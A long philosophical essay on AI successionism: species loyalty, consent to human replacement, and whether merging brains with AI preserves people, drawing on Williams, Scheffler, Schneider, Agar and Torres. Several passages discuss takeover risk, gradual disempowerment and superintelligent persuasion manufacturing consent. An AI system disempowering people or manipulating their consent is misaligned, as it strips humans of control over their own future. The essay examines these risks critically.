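The philosopher Bernard Williams defended favouring humans in *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death. He denied that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. But humans are important to us, and he thought that was reason enough to favour them. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how clever or happy they are.

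This is a direct answer to Sutton, who asked his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. According to the lecture summary in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams said that the charge of prejudice itself involves "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe". He added that even if nature did rank species by how amazing they are, humans might not come first, because the variety of insects is at least as spectacular as anything we have done.

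However, someone can be impartial without believing that the universe cares about anything. A utilitarian can say that a conscious machine's pain matters to the machine just as mine matters to me. Williams rejected only the demand that we be neutral between other species and ourselves. He still thought that their suffering counts for something, as the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out.

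Williams ended with a story about visitors from outer space who are superior to us, benevolent and well informed, but disgusting to look at. They conclude that our part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Some people might find their reasoning persuasive and offer to help. He thought the right thing to ask such a person was "Which side are you on?"

The story is effective because most of us would resist the visitors even if they were correct by their own standards. A strong feeling is not a justification, but the teaching notes raise the question of whether partiality, as a departure from equality, always needs one. Williams had partly answered this in an earlier essay, with the example of a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. The man shouldn't need to check first that morality permits him to choose her, and if he did, he would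 have "one thought too many". The example shows that some loyalties don't need a further reason, though it doesn't show that loyalty to a species is one of them.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery compares humanity to a family. She grants that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to defend. But she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits. She would not have them killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same way about humanity.

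Panickssery says that biology hardwired this preference into her. A commenter replied that he also has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. He is right that having an instinct doesn't justify it. But on reflection, many people would like to be less vindictive, while few would like to love their children less.

### Would this also excuse racism?

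If "they are our kind" is a good reason to favour humans, a racist could apparently use it too. Williams replied that racists seldom rely on race alone. When challenged, they falsely claim that the people they mistreat are less intelligent or less moral. People who favour humans make no such claim about the individuals they help, and don't seem to need one.

This is a fair description of how most racists argue, but it doesn't settle the matter. Williams admitted that a critic could take the lack of further reasons as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes. A candid racist could also drop the false claims and say only that his race matters more to him. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human beings, tend to regard species membership, like race, as morally irrelevant. *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (Patrone, 2013) defends Williams against one of them, Julian Savulescu,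 whose attack Patrone considers the most thorough.

A better answer is that loyalty permits some things and not others. A mother may spend every evening helping her son with his homework, but she may not poison his rival for a scholarship. Racists deny existing people what they are owed, whereas declining to build AI successors deprives nobody, because the successors don't exist. Loyalty to humans can therefore justify not building replacements without justifying cruelty to any conscious machines that already exist. Deleting such machines for our convenience would be much closer to what racists do.

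Shiller's argument from global warming doesn't change this, because it applies only to fairly small sacrifices, and the end of humanity is not a small sacrifice for someone loyal to humanity.

Panickssery adds that people can share a principle of partiality. Everyone could agree that people may put their own families first, though she does not expect you to prefer her family to yours. All living humans could likewise agree to let humanity continue, but they could not all agree to white supremacy, because some of them would be its victims. The agreement among humans would leave out any AI systems with interests of their own, so it can't settle what we would owe them.

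### Heirs and unfinished projects

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also discusses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have babies. The infertility doesn't shorten anyone's life, but Scheffler thinks most of us would find such a world deeply depressing. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that is decades away would lose her reason to continue. He suspects that even reading and music would seem less worthwhile. We already know that almost everyone now alive will be dead in a hundred years, yet this doesn't make our projects seem pointless. Scheffler concludes that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

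If Scheffler is right, the second case in the table is not as harmless as it looks, because the last generation might not be able to live good lives. On equivalence views, extinction would then be bad for the people who live through it. But his claim is a conjecture about psychology, and nobody has observed a last generation. Many people without children live full lives, though they live in a world with other people's children.

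Whether AI could take the place of those future strangers depends on the project. A physicist who only wants somebody to find the correct theory could leave the work to a machine. Cancer research, however, would lose its purpose if machines replaced people, since machines don't get cancer. Traditions fall somewhere in between. A computer could store every known recording of a wedding song, but the tradition of singing it continues only if somebody marries and sings. Conscious AI systems that took up the song and loved it would meet part of Scheffler's concern, but an archive that nobody enjoyed would not.

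Scheffler also argues that to value something is partly to want it to last. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something slightly better. On this view, a library should not burn a medieval manuscript to make room for a slightly more beautiful one, and a better successor does not automatically make up for the loss of humanity.

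Successionists can reply that a large enough improvement might outweigh this reason, and that our ancestors changed too. Few people regret that *Homo erectus* didn't last forever. Panickssery accepts slow change, as long as each generation descends from the previous one and endorses the next. She contrasts our own evolution with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and kind, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas may be better than the chimpanzees, but they don't descend from them. An AI system trained on human writing is harder to classify than the llamas, because it inherits our culture but not our bodies or family ties.

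### Who may decide for everyone?

Even if replacing humanity would turn out well, that alone would not give an AI company the right to do it. A surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would help the patient. A company that set out to replace humanity would be making a far bigger decision for eight billion people, without having asked most of them.

Someone who sincerely accepts his own extinction can't accept it on behalf of anyone else. The journalist Sigal Samuel reports examples of this problem in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In September 2025 she attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a worthy successor. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told her that it would be acceptable if humans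 did not survive, because AI had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. A biologist was excited about merging people with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through the change. Samuel does not name either man, and remarks over drinks don't reveal company policy.

A defender of the companies could answer that no technology has ever had everyone's consent. Nobody voted on the steam engine, which ended many people's way of life, and requiring unanimity would let one unreasonable person stop anything. This is a good objection to requiring consent for every change, but replacing humanity should have to meet a much higher standard than the steam engine did, because it would remove everyone who might object. People who suffered in the early factories, by contrast, could strike, campaign and eventually get laws passed.

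A majority vote would not be enough either. A majority may raise taxes, but it may not have the minority killed or forbid them to have children. Each person would have to decide for themselves. Shiller's proposal allows this because he would not bar anyone from becoming a parent, so the consent argument has little force against his version. But his version would end humanity only if nearly everyone chose not to have children. If a few million people kept having large families, humans would still be here in a thousand years.

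Delaying advanced AI also affects people who have not agreed to the delay. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them. This is a strong reason to build AI that can do medical research, but curing diseases does not require replacing humanity.

Gradual disempowerment makes consent harder to judge. When a hospital buys scheduling software or a ministry automates its benefits office, each manager agrees to one purchase, but nobody agrees to a society in which people no longer decide anything. Treating the purchases as consent to that outcome would be a mistake. A superintelligence that was good enough at persuasion could also get people to agree to almost anything, and their agreement would then be little evidence of real consent.

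### Acting without knowing whether AI has experiences

Even someone who rejects all these arguments has a reason to wait, because extinction is permanent and the successors might not be conscious.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) writes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that an AI tool is "dark inside", meaning that it feels nothing. Her claim is more definite than the evidence allows, since scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. But the argument from uncertainty requires only that we don't know whether AI feels anything.

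Waiting is also risky, because humans might destroy themselves before they create any successor. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or something comparably permanent) over the next hundred years at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war, one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI that does not share our aims. These numbers are only his judgement, but anyone who accepts them should hesitate to hurry AI development as insurance against the other dangers, because that would probably increase the risk from AI, which is the largest of the three.

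Uncertainty about AI consciousness is also a reason to worry about how we treat AI, since companies may already be mistreating large numbers of conscious systems. That possibility justifies more research, and perhaps a rule against building systems whose moral status is seriously in doubt. But we wouldn't give up territory to lobsters because they might feel pain. Similarly, the possibility that AI systems are conscious doesn't justify letting them take over the planet.

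### Worth without performance

Vallor mainly objects to the word "superhuman". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has warned that people may lose control of superhuman AI. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked him how a system without empathy, self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the word hides what we care about in being human and encourages people to think less of themselves.

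This does little to weaken Bengio's warning. A machine doesn't need empathy to take control of a power grid, and Vallor agrees that unreliable AI in infrastructure and weapons is dangerous. Her point is more convincing as a claim about value. Chess champions did not become less valuable when programs started to beat them. If performance determined what people are worth, a grandmother with dementia would matter less than her nurse.

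Williams saw a similar danger in Singer's approach to killing. Singer tests each individual for traits such as self-awareness instead of asking whether it is human. Some humans would fail these tests. Singer accepts this, but many people take it as a reason to reject the tests. The objection is stronger against successionists who admire intelligence than against Shiller, whose argument depends on how well lives go.

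The Catholic Church gives the same idea a religious basis. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, teaches that people's worth comes from being created in the image of God, not from their skills or achievements, so an unconscious patient has as much dignity as a Nobel laureate. Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* is an encyclical (a formal papal letter) about safeguarding the human person in the age of AI. Vox quotes its reference to "the pressing duty to remain profoundly human". According to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on the rights of workers.

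People who do not believe in God need not accept this religious argument for human dignity. Even for believers, it leaves open whether machines could have dignity too. Turing pointed out in 1950 that an all-powerful God could give a soul to a machine if he wished. Human dignity also rules out killing people more clearly than it requires them to have children, and the Church honours priests and nuns who have no children.

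The religious argument rests on the Church's teaching that humans matter to the maker of the universe, while Williams thought that nothing beyond our own point of view could make us matter. Believers and atheists can campaign together against replacement, but their agreement is not extra evidence against it, because at least one of the two assumptions must be wrong.

Samuel finds the papal approach insufficient. She reads it as placing value in humans as they are now, and as accepting technology that cures disease but not technology that augments people. She objects that humans have never stayed the same, since even farming changed our diet and reshaped our jaws. She agrees with Williams that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves, but she wants a humanism we can use to decide which changes to accept.

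Vallor wants a new humanism as well. In an interview reproduced in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), she criticises the classical ideal of a rational, entirely self-determining individual because it was gendered, racialised and speciesist, and because it neglected the care that holds communities together. Her position shows that someone can reject speciesism and still oppose successionism.

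This revised humanism is more realistic about change but harder to defend against a successionist. If humans may change greatly, and species is not what matters, an AI system raised on human culture might be just the next version of us. One way to draw the line is to ask whether living people can take part in the change, stop it, and live with the result. This test would rule out a successor that leaves nobody to judge the result, but it could allow an improvement in hearing.

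### Extinction is different from losing first place

None of these arguments shows that humans must remain the most capable beings on Earth. Scheffler's argument depends on there being future people, but they don't have to be the best mathematicians. A father can put his daughter first without believing that she is the cleverest girl in her school. Williams noted that almost everyone in the Renaissance thought humans were at the centre of the universe. People still fall in love and raise families now that astronomers have shown our location isn't special.

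Losing control to AI is more serious than being surpassed by it. Adults who have no say in how they live have a legitimate complaint even if their rulers feed them well, so the consent argument applies to sidelining as well as to extinction. Being surpassed could also lead to losing control, as it did for gorillas. Someone who doesn't mind being surpassed can still oppose building superintelligence because of that risk.

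The philosopher Nicholas Agar has warned that enhanced humans could have a higher moral status than ordinary people, and might be entitled to sacrifice us for their own ends, much as scientists sacrifice mice. He thinks we should avoid creating such beings, since we have no duty to create them and their needs could take precedence over ours. The same reasoning would apply to AI with a higher moral status than ours.

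The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that there is a moral status higher than ours. He treats moral status as a threshold, so that everyone who qualifies as a person has the same basic rights. This fits how we treat one another, because a genius has no greater right to life than anyone else. The threshold view can't completely rule out a higher status. A mouse could not understand why we think people matter more than mice, and we might be equally unable to understand why something else mattered more than us. But we have no reason to think a higher status exists just because we can't rule it out.

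### Sharing the world

If Buchanan is right, humans and AI systems that count as persons would have equal basic rights, and neither would have to make way for the other. They would still need rules for living together, and our present rules were written for people who can't copy themselves to gain votes. One solution would be to limit copying, and another would be to guarantee humans a fixed share of political power, whatever their numbers. Voters in small American states already have something similar, since Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people. The guarantee would depart from one person, one vote, but without it, anyone who could afford enough computers could create enough AI voters to decide an election.

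Another proposal is to separate the two groups. In the discussion of Panickssery's essay, one participant suggested giving people who want ordinary human lives everything within a billion light years, and people with grander plans the rest. This would remove a lot of competition for land and energy. But another participant replied that many moral disagreements do not depend on distance. Someone who objects to factory farms, for example, would still object if they were all in another galaxy.

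Equal rights might not protect humans from well-meant laws either. Another comment in the same discussion suggested that people might come to regard having an unenhanced child as child abuse, because the child would probably suffer more than an enhanced one. If a government acted on that belief, ordinary humans could die out even in a society that treated them kindly and let them vote. People who want humanity to continue would therefore need a protected right to have ordinary children, as well as a share of power and land. Present law gives them something close to that right, since parents don't need permission to have children who may inherit conditions such as short sight or a bad back.

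## The ethics of surviving only by linking with AI

Some people think guaranteeing ordinary humans a share of land or votes would not protect them for long, because anyone who wants to matter alongside superintelligence will have to connect their brain to it. Humanity would then survive only in an altered form, and critics deny that this would count as survival.

### Must people merge or be left behind?

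In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics*, Warwick (2003) warned that cyborgs, people who have joined their bodies to machines, might act against the interests of humanity. He nevertheless told the Irish Times that people need to upgrade or suffer the consequences (Boran, *Where man and machine will meet*).

In *The Merge* (2017), Altman wrote that humans could either start up digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. Musk has recommended "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence", as Turner and Schneider (2020) report in *Could You Merge With AI?*. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has told people who choose not to upgrade that they "won't be around for very long to influence the debate", according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*.

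Each of these men makes a forecast, gives advice and takes a moral view.

| | Forecast | Advice | Moral view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warwick | People will inevitably link with technology, and those who don't will lose their say | Upgrade | Good for science, but linked people will be different rather than better as humans |
| Altman | The merge has begun and probably can't be stopped | Work out how to do it well, and coordinate worldwide | Probably the best case |
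| Musk | AI will make unaltered people obsolete | Join human and machine intelligence | Mainly a defence against a dangerous technology |
| Kurzweil | Humans will soon merge with machines | Upgrade | Part of a future without ageing, disease or poverty |

The forecasts support the advice only if linking would let people keep up with AI, and the experiments with implants so far give little reason to think it would. The moral views need separate arguments. Altman argues that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so humans and AI should become one team. But humans already belong to one species and still fight wars. Merged humans would also still face rival AI systems with no human part, unless somebody prevented people from building them.

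The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) points out that people usually describe this future both as a contest and as fate. These descriptions fit badly together, since nobody needs to be urged towards something they can't avoid. Altman similarly thought the merge probably couldn't be stopped, but ended his essay by calling for worldwide coordination. If governments could coordinate on merging, they might also be able to coordinate on limiting AI.

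Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* offers a better reason for merging. It argues that the limits needed to prevent merging would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. That would be a serious harm, but merging might not avoid it, because an implant that reads brain signals could be the most intrusive surveillance device ever built.

Suppose it is 2045 and linking works much better than today's evidence suggests. Leila plans staffing at a hospital and sits on her town council. A company offers her a medically safe implant that connects her brain to an AI system. Most of her colleagues already have one, and they settle questions within seconds by exchanging signals that nobody else can follow. If she refuses, the hospital will dismiss her. She can still attend council meetings, but the linked members will have decided everything beforehand.

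### Would Leila still exist?

Whether Leila survives depends on what the company does to her brain and on what makes someone the same person over time. Turner and Schneider describe four main views of personal identity, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

| What makes her the same person | Implant beside an intact brain | Gradual replacement of her brain | Scan and copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her brain and body | She survives | She dies at some point | The copy is someone else |
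| Her memories and character | She survives unless they change drastically | She survives if they carry over | The copy seems to be her, but so does the original |
| An immaterial soul | She survives if the soul stays | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
| Nothing, because the self is an illusion | No lasting self to lose | No lasting self to lose | No lasting self to lose |

An implant that leaves Leila's brain intact is the safest option in the table, but it could still change her a great deal. Suppose that after a year she remembers thousands of other people's conversations, finds her husband's speech unbearably slow and no longer cares about the hospital. He might say he has lost her, though people say the same of a relative who has joined a cult. The philosopher Marya Schechtman defends the *narrative view*, on which what matters is whether Leila can make sense of the change as part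 of her life story. But Turner and Schneider point out that a device can generate such a story for its user. If the implant selected which memories to highlight and supplied the explanations for them, it would be unclear whether the story was still hers.

Copying raises a different problem. In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?*, an extract in Nautilus from her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider illustrates it with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. When the scan ends, he is still lying in the machine with his tumour, while the android begins life with his memories. If having the same memories and character made someone Jake, both would be Jake. But they can't be the same person, because one is about to be exiled to the moon and the other is not. Schneider concludes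 that Jake is the man who walked into the laboratory and out again.

Parfit thought that survival in the strict sense matters less than we assume. On his view, if a copy of Jake loved his family and finished his work, Jake could regard that as about as good as living on. This might comfort someone who expects to die anyway, but it wouldn't help Leila, whose copy would take her job and leave her unemployed.

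Gradual replacement seems to avoid the problem because it leaves no separate original. In his 2010 paper, Chalmers imagined engineers replacing 1% of a brain each month with circuits that did the same work. One month's change seems unlikely to end a life, so the person who remains after 100 months seems to be the same one who began. But many small steps can add up to a large change, just as a man can go bald one hair at a time even though no single loss makes him bald. The engineers could also keep the removed tissue and reassemble it in another body, which would again leave two candidates for the original person.

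Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern that water makes as it flows past rocks. The water changes every moment but the pattern stays, just as the brain replaces its molecules while the person stays. The comparison shows that a person can survive having their molecules replaced, but not that they would survive a change to silicon, because a living brain replaces its molecules with others of the same kind and keeps most of its neurons.

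Schneider argues that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without anyone noticing. The being that left the clinic would remember Leila's childhood, sign her name and sincerely say that the procedure had gone well. It would say this whether or not Leila had survived, so recommendations from earlier customers would be no evidence that those customers had survived.

Consciousness might be easier to investigate. Schneider proposes a *chip test*, in which doctors replace a small part of the brain involved in consciousness with a chip and ask the patient whether any experience has disappeared. A report that colours had vanished would be good evidence that the chip could not support that kind of experience. A report that nothing had changed would be weaker evidence that it could, because a chip that sent the same signals as the old tissue would lead the patient to give the same answers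 even if the experience had gone. The test also couldn't show whether a conscious patient was still the same person.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar argued that this uncertainty is a reason to refuse uploading. A person who uploads dies if machines can't be conscious, and gains less than it seems if they can, because medicine might lengthen her life in other ways. If Leila thinks there is an 80% chance that replacing her brain would preserve her, she would be accepting a one-in-five chance of death to keep her job, which few people would do. The same odds would be attractive to someone in Jake's position, who is close to death and has no other treatment.

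Turner and Schneider recommend adding to the brain rather than replacing parts of it. They also want a government agency to regulate brain devices and require sellers to explain the dispute about identity, much as hospitals provide counselling before genetic tests. This advice is sensible, but it depends on customers being free to refuse the devices.

### Is her choice free?

Transhumanists usually insist that enhancement should be optional, and nobody is forcing Leila to have surgery. But someone who hands her wallet to a mugger also makes a choice, and we call it coerced because the mugger threatens her life, which she is already entitled to. So it matters whether Leila is entitled to what she would lose by refusing.

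She has a clearer claim to a place in public life than to the job. A citizen has a right to take part in governing her town, and a council that required brain surgery for this would be taking that right from her. Employers, however, may normally require new skills. Even so, many countries make employers adapt the workplace for disabled staff, and the law could require the hospital to hold some meetings at ordinary speed. But if linked planners prevented twenty deaths a year, patients could reasonably object to slowing them down.

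Competition could also make everyone accept an implant that nobody wants. If ten equally good planners apply for one post, each has a 10% chance. One of them could improve his chances by getting an implant, but if all ten did, each would have undergone brain surgery and still have a 10% chance. Sports authorities ban doping partly for this reason. A ban on implants might protect Leila from linked rivals, but it wouldn't help if the hospital could give the job to an AI system alone.

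People are also creating the pressure on Leila. Altman leads a company that builds advanced AI and is associated with another that wants to build the link. His forecast may still be true, but people who help create the pressure can't treat giving in to it as free consent. In El Español's *El filósofo Carlos Javier Alonso reflexiona sobre el futuro de la especie* (2026), Alonso denies that the transition is inevitable and thinks people must consciously decide whether to make it or preserve some limits. Leila can't make that decision for her society by accepting or refusing one implant.

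### Who controls the link?

*Transhumanism* (Warwick, 2016) warns that connecting a person's nervous system to a computer network could compromise her autonomy. Glasses, even ones that contain a computer, leave their wearer in charge of herself. The danger of such a connection depends on what it can read, what it can change, and who can switch it off.

If the implant records Leila's intentions as well as her instructions, her manager might learn that she is thinking of leaving. Other councillors might learn how she plans to vote in a secret ballot. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat data from the nervous system as sensitive personal information. Such laws are useful, but a rule that depends on consent protects her very little if she would lose her job for refusing.

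A chip that lets its wearer give orders to a computer could also carry orders to the wearer, as the journalist David González Rubio warns in El Món's *David González revela si los cíborgs son el futuro inevitable*. A less obvious danger is that the chip could change what its wearer wants. Warwick gives the example of deep brain stimulation, which sends electrical signals into the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease, but it can also lift a depressed patient's mood. Warwick observed in *Homo Technologicus* (2016) that a computer could be programmed to cause good feelings in some circumstances and bad feelings in others.

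Suppose the hospital used the implant to make overtime pleasant. Leila would say she was happy and would gladly renew her contract, but her happiness would no longer be evidence that the arrangement was good for her. So any limits on what the implant may change would have to be in place before she received it.

Altman's evidence that the merge has begun is not reassuring. He wrote that phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He also described becoming addicted to the internet and feeling angry and unhappy more often. These examples show companies influencing their users rather than people and machines becoming partners. A closer connection run for the same purposes would probably make this worse.

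People have already lost implants they relied on. The American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants after more than 350 blind people had received them, and users had trouble getting repairs. An experimental implant warned Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, when a seizure was likely. She came to feel it was part of her. When its maker ran out of money, doctors removed the device, although she and her husband had tried to buy it.

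If Leila had also stored ten years of memories through the link, the company that owns it could raise the price tenfold, and she would have to pay or lose them. A law could require the company to let other firms repair the implant and to keep her memories in a form she could use without its permission. But the AI system might run only in the company's data centre, so she could keep her memories and still lose the abilities that had made her employable.

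### What linked people would owe everyone else

*Homo Technologicus* describes what might happen to people who refuse to link their brains with technology. Warwick uses the term only for people whose brain links take them well beyond normal human abilities. Someone with a pacemaker, a chip that opens doors or a brain implant for Parkinson's disease is still an ordinary human by his definition. He compares an ordinary human complaining to a room of linked people with a cow that walks into a room of humans and moos. The humans would ignore the cow, remove her and soon kill her, and he expects linked people to do the same to the human. He also asks whether someone who refused to upgrade would be to linked people roughly what a chimpanzee is to us.

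This forecast is only a guess, and the comparison with cows has a weakness. Unlinked humans, unlike cows, could explain what is wrong with killing them, and linked people would remember having been unlinked. These differences wouldn't guarantee the safety of the unlinked, because people have killed victims whose words they fully understood.

The moral question is whether greater intelligence would give linked people the right to treat the unlinked as cows. If it did, a still more intelligent AI could treat linked people the same way, so linking would protect nobody for long. If not, Warwick's prediction would be a reason to protect the unlinked by law, or not to create such powerful people. Warwick instead uses it as a reason to join them. He writes that, from an individual's point of view, he would be happy with the situation as long as he was linked himself. This may be good advice for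 a frightened individual, but it doesn't help those who remain unlinked.

He does not expect equal access. When BBVA OpenMind asked him about inequality in a 2019 interview, he said he suspected that society would use the technology for financial and political gain, as Europeans had used earlier technology to exploit other countries. In The Nation, Torres goes further, predicting that the technology industry's richest men will never let the masses join them. That prediction is too confident, because companies often make more money by selling to billions of people than to a few, as they do with smartphones. But cheap access would not make people equal if Leila had a basic version and the hospital's owners had one that could read hers.

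In *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, Gerdes uses a method from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they would have in it. In this case, nobody would know whether they would be linked with AI. They would have good reason to guarantee everyone a vote and basic rights, because they might otherwise end up living like Warwick's cow. They might still allow some people to gain extra abilities if this also helped the unlinked, for example through better medicine.

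Gerdes is concerned that people and cyborgs might not share what has allowed humans to understand one another, including similar bodies and vulnerability. This is a difficulty for the method. A linked person may not be able to imagine Leila's life accurately, and Leila certainly couldn't imagine theirs. But the linked person would need to understand very little about Leila to see that she doesn't want to starve or be killed.

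Agar's objection concerns people who get the implant as well as those who refuse it. He accepts moderate improvements but opposes *radical enhancement*, which raises important abilities far beyond what humans can now achieve. He thinks much of what humans rightly value would lose its value for posthumans. For example, Leila might enjoy playing the violin in an amateur quartet and teaching her son chess. With vastly greater abilities, she might find both as dull as stacking blocks. Her new life might contain other pleasures, but she can't value them now.

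Adults rarely regret outgrowing children's games, so losing an old pleasure isn't always a reason against change. But a child who grows up joins other adults, while Leila might leave her son and her friends behind. Agar's objection is therefore strongest if only a few people link. If everyone Leila loved also linked, she would lose the quartet but might keep the friendships.

### Would the human part last?

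Linking with the AI would not protect Leila's job if the AI did nearly all the work. She would slow the system down by checking every staffing decision, and the hospital would have no reason to pay her if she approved them unread. Chess players similarly stopped improving on their computers' moves, and in Bostrom's scenario, minds hand over one function after another until no one conscious remains.

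The human part of a linked system could last without being productive. A homeowner can stay in her house without helping to heat it, because the house exists for her benefit and the law protects her. Linked people could similarly keep control of AI systems that vastly outperformed them, if the systems served them and courts upheld their rights. But their protection would then come from those rights rather than from the link, and a society that could uphold rights for unproductive linked people could do the same for people without implants.

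A supporter of merging might answer that the AI could come to share a person's wishes through long and close connection, and would then not want to discard her. But the connection alone wouldn't guarantee this. The implant might instead change her wishes to suit the AI, and an outside observer might not be able to tell which had happened.

### Is merging another kind of extinction?

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that successionists are only one of the groups that want posthumans to replace our species. Others object to machines pushing us aside but want humans to turn themselves into digital beings. Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist because *Homo sapiens* would disappear in either case. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* applies this argument to Altman and concludes that his way of avoiding extinction would itself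 make humanity extinct.

Altman's words support part of this reading. He told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love the most extreme version of the merge, in which people upload their brains to the cloud, and he later signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for that purpose. But *The Merge* also counts electrodes and even close friendship with a chatbot as forms of merging. Truthdig is less fair when it says that, according to Altman, people who refuse will be enslaved. In the remark it quotes, he was predicting what would happen if no merge took place at all. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not to replace them.

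Torres is right that uploading everyone would end our biological species. But Schneider fears that the procedure would also kill everyone and leave convincing imitations. That would be far worse than people living on as software with their friendships and projects intact.

*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) draws a comparison with twentieth-century eugenics. One example is the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should survive. He then said yes, but added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Eugenics was monstrous because of coercion, not because people wanted such changes for themselves. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of them against their will. The comparison is stronger when people can't refuse, as in Leila's case, or when those in power decide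 that unaltered people should not have children.

Torres also considers the *coexistence view* that posthumans may exist but should not replace us. Torres thinks coexistence would be unstable because posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary humans, who would be useless to them and would take up land and energy that posthumans wanted.

This is a serious worry, but people often protect those who are of no economic use to them, including elderly relatives and strangers with severe disabilities. The first linked people would also have unlinked parents, children and friends. But linked people's concern for the unlinked might weaken over several generations, and even a small minority of hostile posthumans could do great harm. Coexistence would probably need enforceable rights from the beginning, while ordinary humans still had enough power to insist on them. Torres's argument gives no reason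 to think this is impossible, though it shows why goodwill would not be enough.

### Have people been merging all along?

One reply to Torres is that humans have always joined themselves to tools. Torres accepts that stone tools extended the bodies of early humans and that people now store part of their memories in phones, but distinguishes technology that improves human life from technology that would turn us into something else. It is hard to say exactly where one becomes the other, but the distinction can still be useful, just as we can tell a sober driver from a drunk one without knowing which sip made the difference.

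The *extended-mind thesis* goes further than the reply about tools. In 1998 Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there, while a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job for Otto as Inga's memory does for her, and so counts as part of his mind. If they are right, minds already extend beyond the skull, and an implant is less of a break with the past than it seems.

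Turner and Schneider use such cases to question the idea that relying on devices always makes us less independent. A woman who is losing her memory may depend on a device that lets her live alone and recognise her friends. If the device is part of her mind, it is misleading to say she depends on something outside herself.

The thesis has two consequences for Leila that supporters of merging may not welcome. It strengthens her claim against the company, because switching off part of her mind is closer to injuring her than to cancelling a subscription. It also makes the implant less necessary, because if a notebook can be part of someone's mind, so can a phone or glasses, and she might get many of the benefits without surgery. *Cyborgs r us* (2004) similarly argues that people could carry or wear most of the tools that a cyborg has inside the body, so both the threat and the promise of cyborgs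 are smaller than they seem.

Warwick would reject this comparison. He thinks a direct link to the brain can change someone's consciousness in ways a handheld tool can't, by adding new senses, other people's memories and communication by thought alone. He may be right about what future implants could do, but then he can't also reassure people that linking is only the latest in a long series of tools. The history of stone axes and phones becomes less useful for judging an implant's risks as the implant does more that those tools can't.

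Even a large break with the past might be worthwhile if people chose it freely. In *Technological Transcendence*, Blake discusses the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's doubt that people could have a basis for such a choice, since they judge possible lives by human values and may have no grounds for becoming beings with different ones. Blake draws on Richard Volkman's reply that trying to go beyond our limits is part of human nature, which gives us a human reason to become something else.

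Volkman's reply shows that the choice can make sense, but not that it is wise, since many natural desires are better resisted. Nussbaum's doubt goes too far if it rules out every choice that changes a person's values. People emigrate, convert to new religions and become parents without knowing who they will be afterwards, and a government that banned such choices would be oppressive. A reasonable response is to proceed in reversible steps. Leila could try a limited link for a year, have it switched off and then decide without its influence whether she wanted it back, which would be impossible after uploading.

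### When each side could accept linking

Schneider could accept an implant that worked alongside intact brain tissue if buyers understood the uncertainty about whether they would remain the same person. Agar could accept it if the improvement was moderate. Torres supports technology that improves the human condition, and so could probably accept a removable implant if people without one kept their rights and livelihoods. Transhumanists would want adults to be free to go further. Their critics could more easily allow this for a few people than for a group powerful enough to rule everyone else.

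Altman has reason to accept guarantees for the unlinked as well. He hopes for a team whose members all care about everyone's well-being, and he would have to explain why that concern should exclude people who decline an implant.

Under these conditions, the company couldn't read or change Leila's mind beyond agreed limits, or hold her memories hostage, and she could have the implant removed. She could also refuse it and still have an income and a real vote. She would no longer need the implant to survive, but she might still accept it out of curiosity or to do more for her patients.

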